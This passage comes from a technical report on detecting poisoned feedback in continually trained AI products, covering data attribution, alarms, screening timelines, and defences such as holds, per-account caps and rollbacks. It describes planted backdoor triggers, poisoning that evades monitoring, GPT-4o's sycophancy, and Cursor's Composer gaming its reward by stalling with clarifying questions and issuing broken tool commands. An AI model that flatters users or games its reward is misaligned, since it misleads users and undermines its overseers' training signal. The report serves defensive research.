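They average this difference over 150 prompts to get a single direction, the probe. For each training pair, they compute the same kind of difference between the preferred and rejected answers, and the pair's score is the cosine similarity between that difference and the probe. Scoring a pair this way only requires running the model, which takes about a third as much computation as running it and computing a gradient. LESS, the gradient method they used for comparison, also has to compute gradients at several checkpoints.

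The table shows the cost of ranking all the pairs and how often the model still gave harmful answers after retraining without the highest-ranked pairs. Before any pairs were removed, the rate of harmful answers was 7.63%.

| Ranking method | Cost | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe | $30 | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% |
| Gradients (LESS) | $320 | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% |
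| Language model rating toxicity | $500 | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% |
| Random choice | | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% |

The probe uses less than a tenth of the compute that gradients do, and it gives the best result when the operator removes 30,000 pairs. But that is 8% of the data, far more than most attackers could supply. When the operator removes 3,000 pairs, which is closer to the size of a poisoning attack, gradients and the toxicity ratings both do clearly better. A probe might still be useful for a quick first pass over the log, followed by gradients on the records it ranks highly.

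The $30 covers only the ranking. To find 150 suitable prompts, Xiao and Aranguri generated 8,000. For each one, they sampled 100 responses from each model with the formatting instruction and 100 without it, or 3.2 million responses in total. An operator whose alarm already supplies examples could skip most of this work.

To adapt the method to a completion model, the operator would have to generate rejected alternatives, because a log of accepted suggestions has none to subtract. Xiao and Aranguri say they haven't tested the method on reinforcement learning from human feedback.

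They also tried something close to scoring by account. They counted how many of the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs had a preferred answer from each of the 20 language models that produced the answers in the training data. With the best ranking method, removing everything from the four most over-represented models cut harmful answers to 1.17%, compared with 2.86% for the best removal of individual pairs. This is promising for tracing by account, although removing four of 20 sources also discards a lot of harmless data.

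### How soon an alarm sounds

An alarm can be very fast if the operator already counts the right thing. Suppose a behaviour appears in a small share $p$ of requests, and the operator wants to detect a rise of $d$ that is three times as large as random variation. This takes about

$$n\approx\frac{9p}{d^2}$$

requests. If one in 10,000 of Cursor Tab's requests leads to `verify=False`, a doubling would show up after 90,000 requests, or about 20 seconds of traffic. A rise of 4.6%, the effect of one update in the earlier example, would take 43 million requests, or two and a half hours. Both figures assume that users keep asking for the same kinds of code.

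The GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flatter users, shows how long an alarm can take when nobody measures the behaviour, even in a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which gives that figure, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2 says the update combined several changes, including fresher data, changes to how ChatGPT uses its memory of a user, and a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. It also believes that users' ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

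Before release, the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation), which quickly reduced the harm. The rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours. The alarm therefore came about two days after the release finished, even though the behaviour was obvious enough for ordinary users to notice. At Composer's fastest pace, an operator would deploy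 nine more checkpoints in two days.

### Alarms with no attacker behind them

No attacker was involved in the GPT-4o episode. In both of its accounts, OpenAI attributes the flattery to its own training choices, and the ratings came from people who liked the answers. A trace that used flattering answers as its target would probably have returned a very long list of ordinary users. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study by Blank and colleagues, who found sycophancy spread so widely across a preference dataset that a probe couldn't filter it out without removing much of the data.

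Cursor has described two similar cases of Composer exploiting flaws in its reward. In one, Composer learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it didn't write. The share of responses containing an edit began to fall steeply. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor caught this through monitoring and changed the reward function. They don't say how long it took.

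The other case is the deliberately broken tool commands. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken commands as negative examples instead of discarding them. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the company noticed it.

Attribution could have been misleading here. On a task where Composer's work satisfies users only 10% of the time, an honest attempt earns an average of 0.10 − 0.25 = −0.15 under the simplified reward for Cursor Tab, while a broken command has no effect because Cursor discards it. Each rejection of a failed attempt makes the model less likely to make an honest attempt again, and since the probabilities must add up to one, a broken command becomes more likely. Attributing the probability of a broken command would therefore give the highest scores to users who honestly rejected bad work, and the broken commands themselves wouldn't be in the training data.

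Before blaming anyone, an operator could look at how concentrated the scores are across accounts. An attack is a likely explanation if fifty new accounts out of a million make up most of the total. If the total is spread about equally across thousands of long-standing accounts, engineers should check the reward first.

Attackers can also raise alarms. Rose and colleagues assume that people who report errors are honest, but warn that a malicious reporter could flood the system with reports or frame an innocent user. In the coding assistant, an attacker might report correct, secure suggestions as faulty. The operator would then trace secure code to the programmers who accepted it. Someone should confirm that the reported behaviour is bad before starting a trace.

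The same problem arises in federated learning, where many participants train a shared model on their own devices. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for identifying malicious participants after someone reports a misclassified input. The 2024 version leaves to future work both deliberately crafted reports and attacks that reduce a model's overall accuracy, which provide no particular input to trace.

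### The alarm that never sounds

Some poisoning would not noticeably change any metric the operator monitors. In *LLM Hypnosis*, the poisoned model chose false financial news 39 percentage points more often than before. If one request in a million concerns that news, the model's average accuracy falls by 0.00004 percentage points, and a test of 1,000 random requests has a 0.1% chance of including a question about it. Users may not complain either, because someone who asks about the news probably doesn't know the right answer.

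Behaviour that depends on a rare trigger is just as hard to detect. OLMo 2 still refused most harmful requests that came without a formatting instruction, so safety tests that use plain requests would have missed its new behaviour. Nautiyal could measure his planted behaviour because he knew the trigger, "frobnitz", and wrote 20 test prompts containing it. An operator who did not know the word would have no reason to include it in a test.

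Xiao and Aranguri found the behaviour in OLMo 2 without knowing what to look for. They took a random sample of real users' prompts, compared the model's responses before and after training, and measured how similar each change was to each training pair in a sample. An algorithm then grouped prompts and pairs with similar patterns. One group showed that the model had learned to put titles in bold, and another showed that it had started giving longer replies to short greetings. Another group contained harmful requests that the model used to refuse, along with the training pairs that rewarded compliance.

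An operator could run such a comparison after every update, as an alarm that also points to the records. But people still have to look at each group and decide whether it matters, and the behaviour has to appear in the sample. In a sample of 350 prompts, about the size of Xiao and Aranguri's example, a change that affects 1% of requests has a 97% chance of appearing at least once, but the chance falls to about 3% if the change affects one request in 10,000.

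## Does a fast trace point at the right records?

A trace that takes a minute doesn't help if it ranks clean records above poisoned ones. The test closest to a feedback loop is Nautiyal's experiment with the made-up words "frobnitz" and "QZXBT", because it used reinforcement learning and he knew which rollouts had reinforced the behaviour. He also released BehaviorTrace, software that checks whether something simpler than attribution could explain a good score, and in his experiment something simpler usually could.

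### A planted behaviour with a known cause

Nautiyal first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open language model, on ten examples that paired "frobnitz" with the answer "QZXBT". He then trained it for 1,000 steps with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which generates several responses to each prompt and reinforces those with higher rewards than the rest of their group. Each step used 16 responses in groups of four. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". The responses that earned it were the poison, about 9% of the total.

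To check whether these responses caused the behaviour, he retrained the model without them in an earlier, closely matched version of the setup. The share of test prompts that produced "QZXBT" fell by 15 to 35 percentage points, but it didn't change when he removed the same number of other responses instead.

The table shows the share of the top k responses in each ranking that were poisoned, where k is the total number of poisoned responses. GAS, like UTrace, is TracIn with cosine similarity instead of the dot product.

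| Ranking method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GAS | 40.4% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| TracIn at saved checkpoints | 40.2% | 39.2% | 41.3% |
| Gradient size alone, no target | 42.2% | 39.6% | 38.5% |
| Recent responses only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance | 9.4% | 9.4% | 8.6% |

GAS looks less impressive when compared with gradient size, which uses no information about "QZXBT" but still reached 4.2 to 4.5 times chance and beat GAS in two of the three runs.

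The baseline limited to recent responses copies the structure of Hu and colleagues' method, which attributes each change to the latest round of data. It found nothing because the bonuses stopped after step 200.

### Why gradient size predicted the poison

GRPO computes each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the response's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of four earns a bonus of 8 and the others earn nothing, the average is 2 and the standard deviation is 4, so the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A bonus of 1 would give the same advantages. If all four responses earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the model.

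The size of a step's gradient therefore depends largely on how many of its groups had unequal rewards. The planted bonuses made rewards unequal, so ranking steps by gradient size found the ones that contained them, as it would have for any other bonus.

A live product usually has only one response per user request, so its operator can't normalise rewards within a group of responses. Nautiyal warns that gradient size may behave differently under other training methods. But ranking records by gradient size takes almost no extra work once an operator has the gradients, and a targeted method needs to beat that ranking to show that it can find the cause.

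These rankings also couldn't distinguish between responses within a step, because Nautiyal saved one gradient per step and all 16 responses got the same score. In the early steps that changed the model, 43–47% of responses were poisoned, and even a perfect ranking of steps could have raised that share only to 55–58%. Every method, including random choice, stayed within about three percentage points of chance. An operator that saves only one gradient per batch would have the same problem on a larger scale, since one score would cover thousands of users.

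### Separate gradients gave unstable answers

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. His logs contained only codes derived from the original texts, so he generated new responses from the checkpoint at step 100. He measured how often a method ranked a response containing "QZXBT" above a response from the same group that didn't contain it. This measure is called the AUC, and guessing would score 0.5.

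By step 100, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained the word. A response without it had become unusual for the model, so the average log-probability of a response's tokens, which Nautiyal calls fluency, was enough to tell the two kinds apart. Fluency had its smallest advantage in the third run, where the word was least common. It scored 0.724 there, compared with 0.721 for gradient size and 0.669 for GAS. An operator who starts a trace early, when perhaps 5% of suggestions contain `verify=False`, might therefore have less trouble with this effect.

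After he corrected for fluency, the runs disagreed:

| Run | GAS | Gradient size alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

When he generated a new set of responses from the second run's checkpoint, the score for GAS fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which is indistinguishable from guessing. Before the experiment, he had defined success as clearly beating both chance and gradient size, and no run did. A researcher who had done only the second run could easily have reported that attribution worked.

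Setup errors can also hide a real signal. Nautiyal's first version saved the first 65,536 numbers of each gradient instead of a random projection of the whole gradient. Those numbers covered the embeddings of only about 43 tokens, none of them in "QZXBT", so no method could have answered this question from the stored gradients. He then switched to a sketch that covers the whole gradient.

His invented target, which put "QZXBT" at the start of a reply, failed because a layer's gradient depends on its inputs, which depend on the preceding text. The same word therefore has a different gradient in the middle of a sentence.

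The target taken from real responses did match the gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens in all three runs, but it didn't match the gradient of the whole response, where those few tokens were a small part of the text. For a short setting such as `verify=False`, scoring individual tokens might therefore work better than scoring whole records. Nautiyal calls this a lead rather than a validated method, and it may not help with a behaviour like flattery, which can run through an entire answer.

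All of this comes from one independent researcher working with one small model and one planted word. A text search for "QZXBT" combined with the rewards would have found nearly all the poisoned records, so the experiment can't show how much attribution adds when a behaviour has no telltale word. *RL-IF*'s correlations of about 0.2 on robot tasks are also discouraging. *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) is more positive, reporting that gradient scores detected most of the unfaithful reasoning during PPO training, but that mistakes in the reference examples can make the scores less accurate.

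### Poison in fixed datasets

Attribution has a much better record on fixed datasets. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) introduced GAS in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*. They found that gradient size can also hide poisoned training examples. They trained an image classifier on 10,000 photographs of frogs and aeroplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labelled as aeroplanes. The classifier then labelled every new zero an aeroplane, but standard attribution methods didn't consistently rank the training zeros among the five most influential images.

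The classifier had learned the zeros so easily that their loss, and therefore their gradients, became tiny. Hammoudeh and Lowd fixed this by using cosine similarity, a correction they call renormalisation. Suppose the target's gradient in the earlier three-weight example is still (2, −1, 1):

| Record | Gradient | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poisoned record, almost fully learned | (0.02, −0.01, 0.01) | 0.06 | 1.00 |
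| Honest record on another subject | (3, 1, 0) | 5 | 0.65 |

The dot product puts the honest record far ahead, while the cosine similarity puts the poisoned one first.

In a harder test, 50 poisoned examples were hidden among 67,349 ordinary ones used to train a language model with 125 million weights to classify text as positive or negative. GAS identified the poison almost perfectly, so rare poison is not always hard to find. But Hammoudeh and Lowd gave the method a known target, and the attacker had designed all 50 examples to change the model's response to one phrase. An attacker who has to wait for a coding assistant to suggest an insecure line has less control over the gradients.

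Results on larger language models vary more. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models with seven or eight billion weights on data in which about one record in 20 was poisoned with a hidden trigger. Influence functions, TracIn and LoGra did about as well as random choice, with between 1% and 8% of each method's ten highest-ranked records poisoned on average. Almost all of the top 100 records ranked by the paper's own method, RepT, were poisoned.

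RepT combines the model's activations at the end of the prompt with a gradient at the start of the response. This suits an attack with a trigger in the prompt. It might work less well when `verify=False` appears forty tokens into a suggestion, because the start of the response may look ordinary.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the test closest to a case of poisoned ratings in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*. They took 15,000 human preferences between pairs of answers and reversed some labels to favour long or sycophantic answers. Influence functions reached an AUC of 0.80 for the length bias and 0.711 for sycophancy. These scores are well above most of Nautiyal's, although he compared responses only within the same group.

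Min and colleagues needed as few as 50 trusted examples to build the target, but the examples had to resemble the training data. When the examples came from a different dataset, the AUC fell to 0.620. They also had people check the original preferences, whose labels nobody had reversed. Of the 100 records with the most suspicious scores, 47 had the wrong label, compared with 13 of 100 chosen at random. This would help someone clean up a dataset, but 38 of the 100 suspicious records were labeled correctly and the other 15 were ties.

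### When no small group of records is responsible

All these tests assume there is a limited set of bad records to find. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) describe a case with no such set. They measured how often OLMo 3 7B changed a correct answer to a wrong one when the user objected. DPO training raised the rate from 12% to 32%.

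In about half of the training pairs, a large model had written the preferred answer and a small model the rejected one. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one. Training on these pairs alone produced a model that gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the labels were swapped.

Yet no individual record looked responsible. The user corrected a fact in only 11 of about 260,000 pairs, and none of those 11 showed the model wrongly giving in. When only one of the two answers in a pair accepted a user's false claim, that answer was preferred just 10.6% of the time, so the records, read individually, seemed to discourage sycophancy.

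Blank and colleagues then tried the probe that Xiao and Aranguri had used to remove more than half of the harmful behaviour in OLMo 2. Removing the 60,000 highest-ranked pairs didn't reduce sycophancy in OLMo 3. They also used a different method to pick the 25,000 pairs predicted to encourage sycophancy most. Training on these pairs with OLMo 3's own settings had no more effect on sycophancy than training on 25,000 random pairs. About 75,000 random pairs were enough to produce the full effect, so an operator could delete more than 70% of the data without solving the problem.

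Results can differ with other data. The same selection method did find pairs in an older preference dataset, Tulu 2.5, that encouraged sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that in human preference data the pressure to agree varies with the subject, the user's openness and whether the user's claim is true. Blank and colleagues also tested only one form of sycophancy, and only in models with seven or eight billion weights.

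A ranking can mislead an operator because it always puts some records at the top, even when they are no more to blame than the rest. To check for this, the operator can train one model without the top-ranked records and another without the same number of random records, then compare their behaviour. If there is no difference, the ranking does not justify suspending accounts. At the earlier estimate of 16 minutes per training pass on Composer, this check could fit within a cycle if the attack came from a single batch.

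A deliberate attack can also depend on honest records. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) reports that a small set of poisoned examples sometimes failed to teach a model to respond to a hidden trigger, but worked when mixed with clean examples that had the same task and format. The contrast showed the model that the trigger was what mattered. Someone who tested only the poisoned records could therefore conclude that they were harmless. Removing the clean records might also stop the attack, so an honest user's records could receive a high influence score.

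Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) show in *Rescaled Influence Functions* that adding up individual influence-function scores tends to underestimate the effect of removing a set of records, even in simple models. They constructed poisoning attacks that ordinary influence functions miss but their corrected version detects.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose attribution works far better than it did in BehaviorTrace, catching 90% of poisoned records and wrongly flagging only 1% of honest ones. Suppose also that an attacker has hidden 100 poisoned records among the 500,000 in one of Composer's cycles. That may be enough for the attack to work, since *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that when GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on poisoned examples, the amount of clean data made little difference to the attack's success. However, that experiment didn't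 use feedback from users.

The method correctly flags 90 records and wrongly flags about 4,999. The share of flagged records that are poisoned is

$$\frac{0.9\times100}{0.9\times100+0.01\times499{,}900}=\frac{90}{5{,}089}\approx1.8\%.$$

If one record in 20 were poisoned, as in the test by Li and colleagues, about 83% of the records flagged by the same method would be poisoned. High precision in such a test is therefore weak evidence of high precision in a product where one record in 5,000 is poisoned.

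The assumed accuracy is also optimistic. A method with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate must have an AUC of at least 0.89, but Min and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.80 and 0.711.

Someone then has to read the flagged records. The table assumes thirty seconds for each, which is a guess.

| Honest records wrongly flagged | Total flags | Share poisoned | Reading time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
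| 1% | 5,089 | 1.8% | 42 hours |
| 0.1% | 590 | 15% | 4.9 hours |
| 0.01% | 140 | 64% | 1.2 hours |

At a 1% false-alarm rate, nine people would have to read without a break to get through the flagged records in a five-hour cycle. The earlier estimate for searching the gradient store for the same cycle was half a minute. If each record is a long session with a coding agent that takes ten minutes to check, the operator needs about 170 reviewers. A more accurate method would reduce this reviewing work, but more GPUs wouldn't.

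A language model could do some of the reading. In the tests by Min and colleagues, GPT-4o was worse than influence functions at finding the reversed labels, but newer models would probably do better. Neither people nor models can tell from one accepted suggestion whether the user was malicious or careless.

The operator could skip the review and drop every flagged record before training. This would lose only 1% of the honest feedback and leave ten poisoned records, probably too few to have much effect. False alarms are much less harmful here than when the operator suspends accounts. But the dropped records wouldn't be a random 1%, so the model might lose useful feedback on the kind of code the attacker chose. The plan also relies on catching 90% of the poison, and no test on reinforcement learning has shown that this is realistic.

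### Grouping the flags by account

An operator who wants to find the attackers can read fewer records by looking for accounts with several flags. Suppose the 500,000 records come from 50,000 accounts with ten records each, and the operator reviews any account with at least three flags. The table uses the same 90% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate as before.

| Situation | Attackers' accounts reviewed | Honest accounts reviewed |
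| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten attackers' accounts with ten poisoned records each, false alarms at random | 10 of 10 | About 6 |
| The same attackers, but all false alarms in 500 honest accounts | 10 of 10 | 500 |
| 100 attackers' accounts with one poisoned record each, false alarms at random | Fewer than 1 of 100 | About 6 |

In the first case, reviewers spend 80 minutes reading about 160 records instead of 5,089. Most of the accounts they review belong to attackers.

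The third case is another example of UTrace's weakness, and grouping linked accounts helps only if the attacker has left links between them.

The second case may be more common, because false alarms are unlikely to be random. Some programmers regularly turn off certificate checks when they test software on their own machines. They would repeatedly accept `verify=False` for good reason, and their accounts would look much like an attacker's. Comparing each account with others that do similar work would be fairer than comparing it with all users.

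## Does detection arrive before a poisoned update ships?

Even perfectly accurate screening fails if the results arrive after deployment. The table shows one batch of feedback going through screening in three kinds of product. In each, attribution wrongly flags 0.1% of honest records, and ten reviewers spend thirty seconds on each flagged record. "Measured" means a company or research team has published the figure. "Assumed" covers guesses and anything calculated from them, including the earlier estimates for Composer.

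| Step | Recommender | Coding assistant | Chat model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interval between updates | 5 minutes (assumed) | 5 hours (measured) | 10 weeks (measured) |
| Records per update | 1 million (assumed) | 500,000 (assumed) | 10 million (assumed) |
| From end of collection to deployment | Almost none (assumed) | 2.5 hours (assumed) | 2 weeks (assumed) |
| Scoring | 12 seconds (assumed) | 16 minutes (assumed) | 80 minutes (assumed) |
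| Querying | 1 minute (assumed) | 30 seconds (assumed) | 10 minutes (assumed) |
| Review | 50 minutes (assumed) | 30 minutes (assumed) | 1 working day (assumed) |
| Decision | 10 minutes (assumed) | 30 minutes (assumed) | 1 day (assumed) |
| Deployment | Seconds (assumed) | Under 2 minutes (measured in simulated training) | 1 day (measured) |

### A recommender updated within minutes

*Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) describes a model that picks adverts for more than 400 million users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform. The model has only 160 million weights, so 100 GPUs could score a million records of 500 tokens in about 12 seconds. Kuaishou trains it continually on small batches and sends new weights to the serving machines "in real time". The paper gives no interval, so the five minutes in the table is a guess based on ByteDance's Monolith.

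Scoring and querying fit into the five minutes between updates, but review doesn't. The ten reviewers would finish 50 minutes later, after ten more updates, and keeping up would take 100 reviewers working at once. The operator could only drop flagged records without reading them.

Kuaishou's design creates another difficulty. The main model learns partly from logged reactions and partly from a reward model, which Kuaishou trains on real users' responses to adverts and uses to score adverts that the main model proposes. Fake clicks could corrupt the reward model, and the main model would then be misled by its own proposals with inflated scores. Tracing the main model back to those records would not identify the attacker, so the operator would also have to trace the reward model's scores back to the clicks.

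Some recommenders leave much more time for detection. Netflix updates the homepage model in *GenPage* (2026) once a day, so an hour of screening would be a small delay.

### A coding assistant updated every five hours

Jackson and colleagues don't say how Cursor divides the five hours, so the table is based on the assumption that collection takes half of them. Screening then takes about an hour and a quarter and finishes before the planned deployment. If the model was trained during screening and the screening finds poison, the operator has to train again without the flagged records and repeat the tests. If training takes 16 minutes and the tests take an hour, the clean checkpoint is ready a few minutes after the planned deployment.

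The operator could save some of that time by computing each gradient as soon as the model responds, then multiplying it by the reward when the user reacts.

This timeline holds only if the records are short. If they were long agent sessions that took ten minutes each to check, the ten reviewers would need almost ten hours and miss the deadline by more than seven hours.

RINSE is also too late, because its five rounds take up to 25 hours if each round is a five-hour deployment. By then, users have spent 20 hours using four successive checkpoints influenced by the earliest records.

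That delay comes from waiting for users. A developer that trains against a reward model can run many rounds between two deployments, because no user has to react to the model's responses. An ordinary round in the detoxification test by Hu and colleagues took 88 seconds, so five would take about seven minutes. RINSE could score those rounds and retrain before any user received the weights. But it would be scoring the model's own rollouts, and any poisoned ratings would again be in the reward model's training data.

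### A chat model updated over weeks

Screening the chat model takes less than three days of the two weeks available. The operator could also screen each week's ratings as they come in and finish most of the work before training starts.

The weak step here is choosing which behavior to screen for. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before its April 2025 update of GPT-4o, so it probably wouldn't have screened for it. A 90-minute trace would have made no difference either, because noticing the problem and rolling back the update took nearly all of the four days between release and recovery. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), the rollback reached free users overnight and was due to reach paying users later that day.

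### Holding feedback back

An operator can allow more time for every step by waiting before it trains on new feedback. A 24-hour holding period would leave enough time for even a ten-hour review. Reviewers would also see more of an attack at once, and the company's fraud team might already have closed some of the accounts involved.

The price is stale data. At five hours per cycle, a 24-hour hold means training on responses from a checkpoint about five versions old. In principle, the optimizer can correct for this by multiplying each record's contribution by

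$$w=\frac{\pi(a\mid s,\theta_{\text{new}})}{\pi(a\mid s,\theta_{\text{old}})},$$

the new model's probability of giving the response divided by the old model's. If every token in a 100-token response has become 1% more likely, $w$ is $1.01^{100}$, or about 2.7. For 1,000 tokens it is about 21,000, and a few such records would swamp the rest of the batch. Developers therefore cap or approximate the ratio, which keeps training stable but leaves part of the error in place. SemiAnalysis, a newsletter on the AI and chip industries, notes that reinforcement learning tolerates some staleness but that samples which are too old make the model learn worse.

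The operator could keep the data on-policy by leaving the old checkpoint in service during the hold. The interval between updates would then grow from five hours to about 29.

Kuaishou's advertising model would probably handle old responses better, because it already trains on lists of adverts that other systems produced. For its own lists, it uses the probabilities recorded at serving time as a reference, unless its current probabilities differ too much from them.

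But recommenders perform worse when they fall behind their users' tastes. In ByteDance's simulation, a model that wasn't updated during two days of testing scored about 79.4, compared with 79.8 for one updated every half hour. Liu and colleagues report a far larger gap in a live test on one of the company's advertising models, where continual training improved the same measure by 14% to 18% over batch training. They don't say how old the batch model's data was, so the loss in performance per hour of delay can't be calculated from this result.

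### Releasing to a few users first

A staged release limits how many people a poisoned checkpoint can reach before an alarm goes off. Kuaishou tested the recommendation model in *UniFormer* (2026) on 5% of traffic for seven days. But that model was a new architecture, and no operator could test each five-hour update for a week.

Shorter trials catch large changes. By the earlier formula, a trial on 5% of Cursor Tab's traffic would detect a doubling of `verify=False` suggestions, from one in 10,000 requests to two, in about six and a half minutes. Detecting the 4.6% rise from a single small poisoned update would take 52 hours. A half-hour trial at 5% would therefore catch a crude attack with little delay, but it would miss an attacker who spreads the change over many small updates.

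Staging also slows the collection of on-policy data. If only one user in twenty has the new checkpoint, it takes 40 hours to collect the feedback that a full release would collect in two. The operator could use feedback from the other nineteen, but they are rating responses from the old checkpoint, so a long trial makes the feedback stale, as a holding period does.

### Limiting each account

Hillel and colleagues showed that one ordinary user can change a model for everyone, so an obvious defence is to cap how many of each account's records enter training. Unlike a hold, a cap adds no delay and leaves the data on-policy.

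How much a per-account cap slows an attacker depends on how often it resets. With a limit of two records per five-hour cycle, a single account can deliver 100 poisoned records in 50 cycles, or a little over ten days. With a limit of five per month, an attacker needs 20 accounts to deliver 100 within the month.

A cap could discard a lot of honest feedback. CodeBuddy's average user makes 273 completion requests a day, so a daily limit of 20 per user would exclude more than 90% of the log. But an operator that already trains on only a small sample can choose that sample evenly across accounts and lose almost nothing. It would mainly have to check that the model doesn't get worse for the heaviest users, whose work may differ from everyone else's.

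The defence fails when accounts are easy to create. Wang and Feizi, in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning* (2023), point out that one attacker may pose as many users. An operator can make this harder by giving new accounts less weight for their first few weeks, but the model then learns more slowly from new customers.

### Rolling back without waiting for a trace

Rolling back to an older checkpoint is the fastest remedy once users have a bad one, and developers can do it without knowing who caused the problem. But it also discards every legitimate improvement made since the older checkpoint.

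Rolling back a recommender can discard a lot of user feedback. ByteDance saves Monolith's training state once a day and found that saving so rarely caused almost no loss of quality when hardware failed. In the company's example, one of 1,000 machines fails about every ten days, losing a day's feedback from 15,000 of 15 million users. Rolling back the whole model to the last snapshot could lose a day's feedback from all 15 million.

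Even honest users' feedback can undo a rollback. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) explains how a temporary campaign on a platform can have lasting effects, because users' responses to it enter the training data and change what the system recommends after the campaign ends. Responses to a poisoned checkpoint could also affect the model after the checkpoint is rolled back.

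The simplest clean-up is to roll back to the last clean checkpoint and discard all feedback collected since. In an on-policy loop, this loses less useful data than it seems, because most of that feedback comes from checkpoints the operator has abandoned and would be off-policy even if none of it were poisoned. The operator loses a few cycles of progress but doesn't need to know which records were poisoned. It needs attribution only to find the accounts that submitted them, which could otherwise repeat the attack.

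For a chat model, discarding everything could mean losing ten weeks of ratings, so removing only the suspect ones is more attractive. Individual records also matter for Netflix's homepage model. Each daily update mixes the latest data with a sample of older data, and Netflix periodically retrains the model on a much longer history. A poisoned record in such a system could return to training weeks after a rollback unless the operator deletes it from the archive.

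Retraining without the suspect records requires at least another training pass and another round of tests. Removing too many records can also make the model worse. When Liu and colleagues varied how much RINSE discarded, settings of 10% to 20% worked best, and on HalfCheetah a setting of 50% ended with lower rewards than no filtering.

### What timestamps can guarantee

Most defences assume a limit on how many records an attacker can poison. Wang and Feizi limit the attack in time instead, because an attacker may be able to create unlimited records but can't backdate them on the operator's servers. They use two measures:

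$$\text{earliness}=t_{\text{end}}-t_{\text{first}}+1,\qquad \text{duration}=t_{\text{last}}-t_{\text{first}}+1.$$

Here $t_{\text{end}}$ is when data collection ends, and $t_{\text{first}}$ and $t_{\text{last}}$ are the dates of the first and last poisoned records. If an attack runs from Monday to Wednesday and collection ends on Friday, the attack's earliness is five days and its duration is three.

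Temporal aggregation, a defence against data poisoning, trains a separate classifier for each period and lets the most recent $k$ classifiers vote. An attack that began $\tau$ periods ago can affect only the last $\tau$ classifiers. The winning answer is therefore safe if its lead among the older classifiers is greater than $\tau$, however many records the attacker poisoned.

Suppose 20 of 24 classifiers vote for the right category and four for a wrong one. If an attacker controls the latest seven, at worst all seven switch from right to wrong, and the right category still wins 13 to 11. With eight, the vote could be tied.

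Wang and Feizi tested this on 191,939 news headlines, with one classifier per month. With 24 classifiers voting, a sizable share of the test headlines were provably safe from attacks that began up to 8 to 11 months earlier, or that lasted up to 6 to 9 months. Ordinary accuracy was only about 54%, since there were 41 categories, and voting reduced it slightly.

Adding older training data can lower a classifier's accuracy on some subjects and raise it on others. When Wang and Feizi trained a classifier on twelve months of headlines instead of one month, its accuracy fell from 59% to 26% on world news but rose from 52% to 62% on travel.

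Composer can't use this defence directly, for two reasons. First, the guarantee requires classifiers that share no poisoned data beyond a known number of periods, but Cursor trains each checkpoint from the one before, so poison in an early cycle can affect every later checkpoint. Second, a coding agent writes long answers, and separate models can't simply vote on those. Voting might suit a smaller component, such as a reward model that judges whether an answer is good or bad.

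The protection also shrinks as updates become more frequent. Seven periods last seven months with monthly training but only 35 hours with five-hour cycles, which an attacker could get around by starting two days early. An operator would do better to train each voter on a week or a month of feedback, even if it deploys new checkpoints several times a day.

### Limiting the damage from attackers who adapt

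An attacker in a live loop can watch how the model changes and adjust the next batch of feedback. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate, without identifying any poisoned record, a limit on the harm such an attacker can do. They assume that each record has a fixed probability of being poisoned and that the attacker faces certain constraints, such as a maximum size for the data, but they allow the attacker to know everything about the model.

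Their bound on the average harm over a long run is

$$\max_{\theta,\,z}\Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}\big[\lambda(\theta')\big]-\lambda(\theta)\Big).$$

Here $\ell(\theta)$ is the harm done by a model with weights $\theta$, $z$ is the attacker's next record, $\theta'$ are the weights after the update, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance. The function $\lambda$ assigns a number to each setting of the weights. Whatever the attacker does, the increases and decreases in $\lambda$ cancel over a long run, so including them doesn't change the average harm. The researchers choose $\lambda$ to make the maximum as low as possible.

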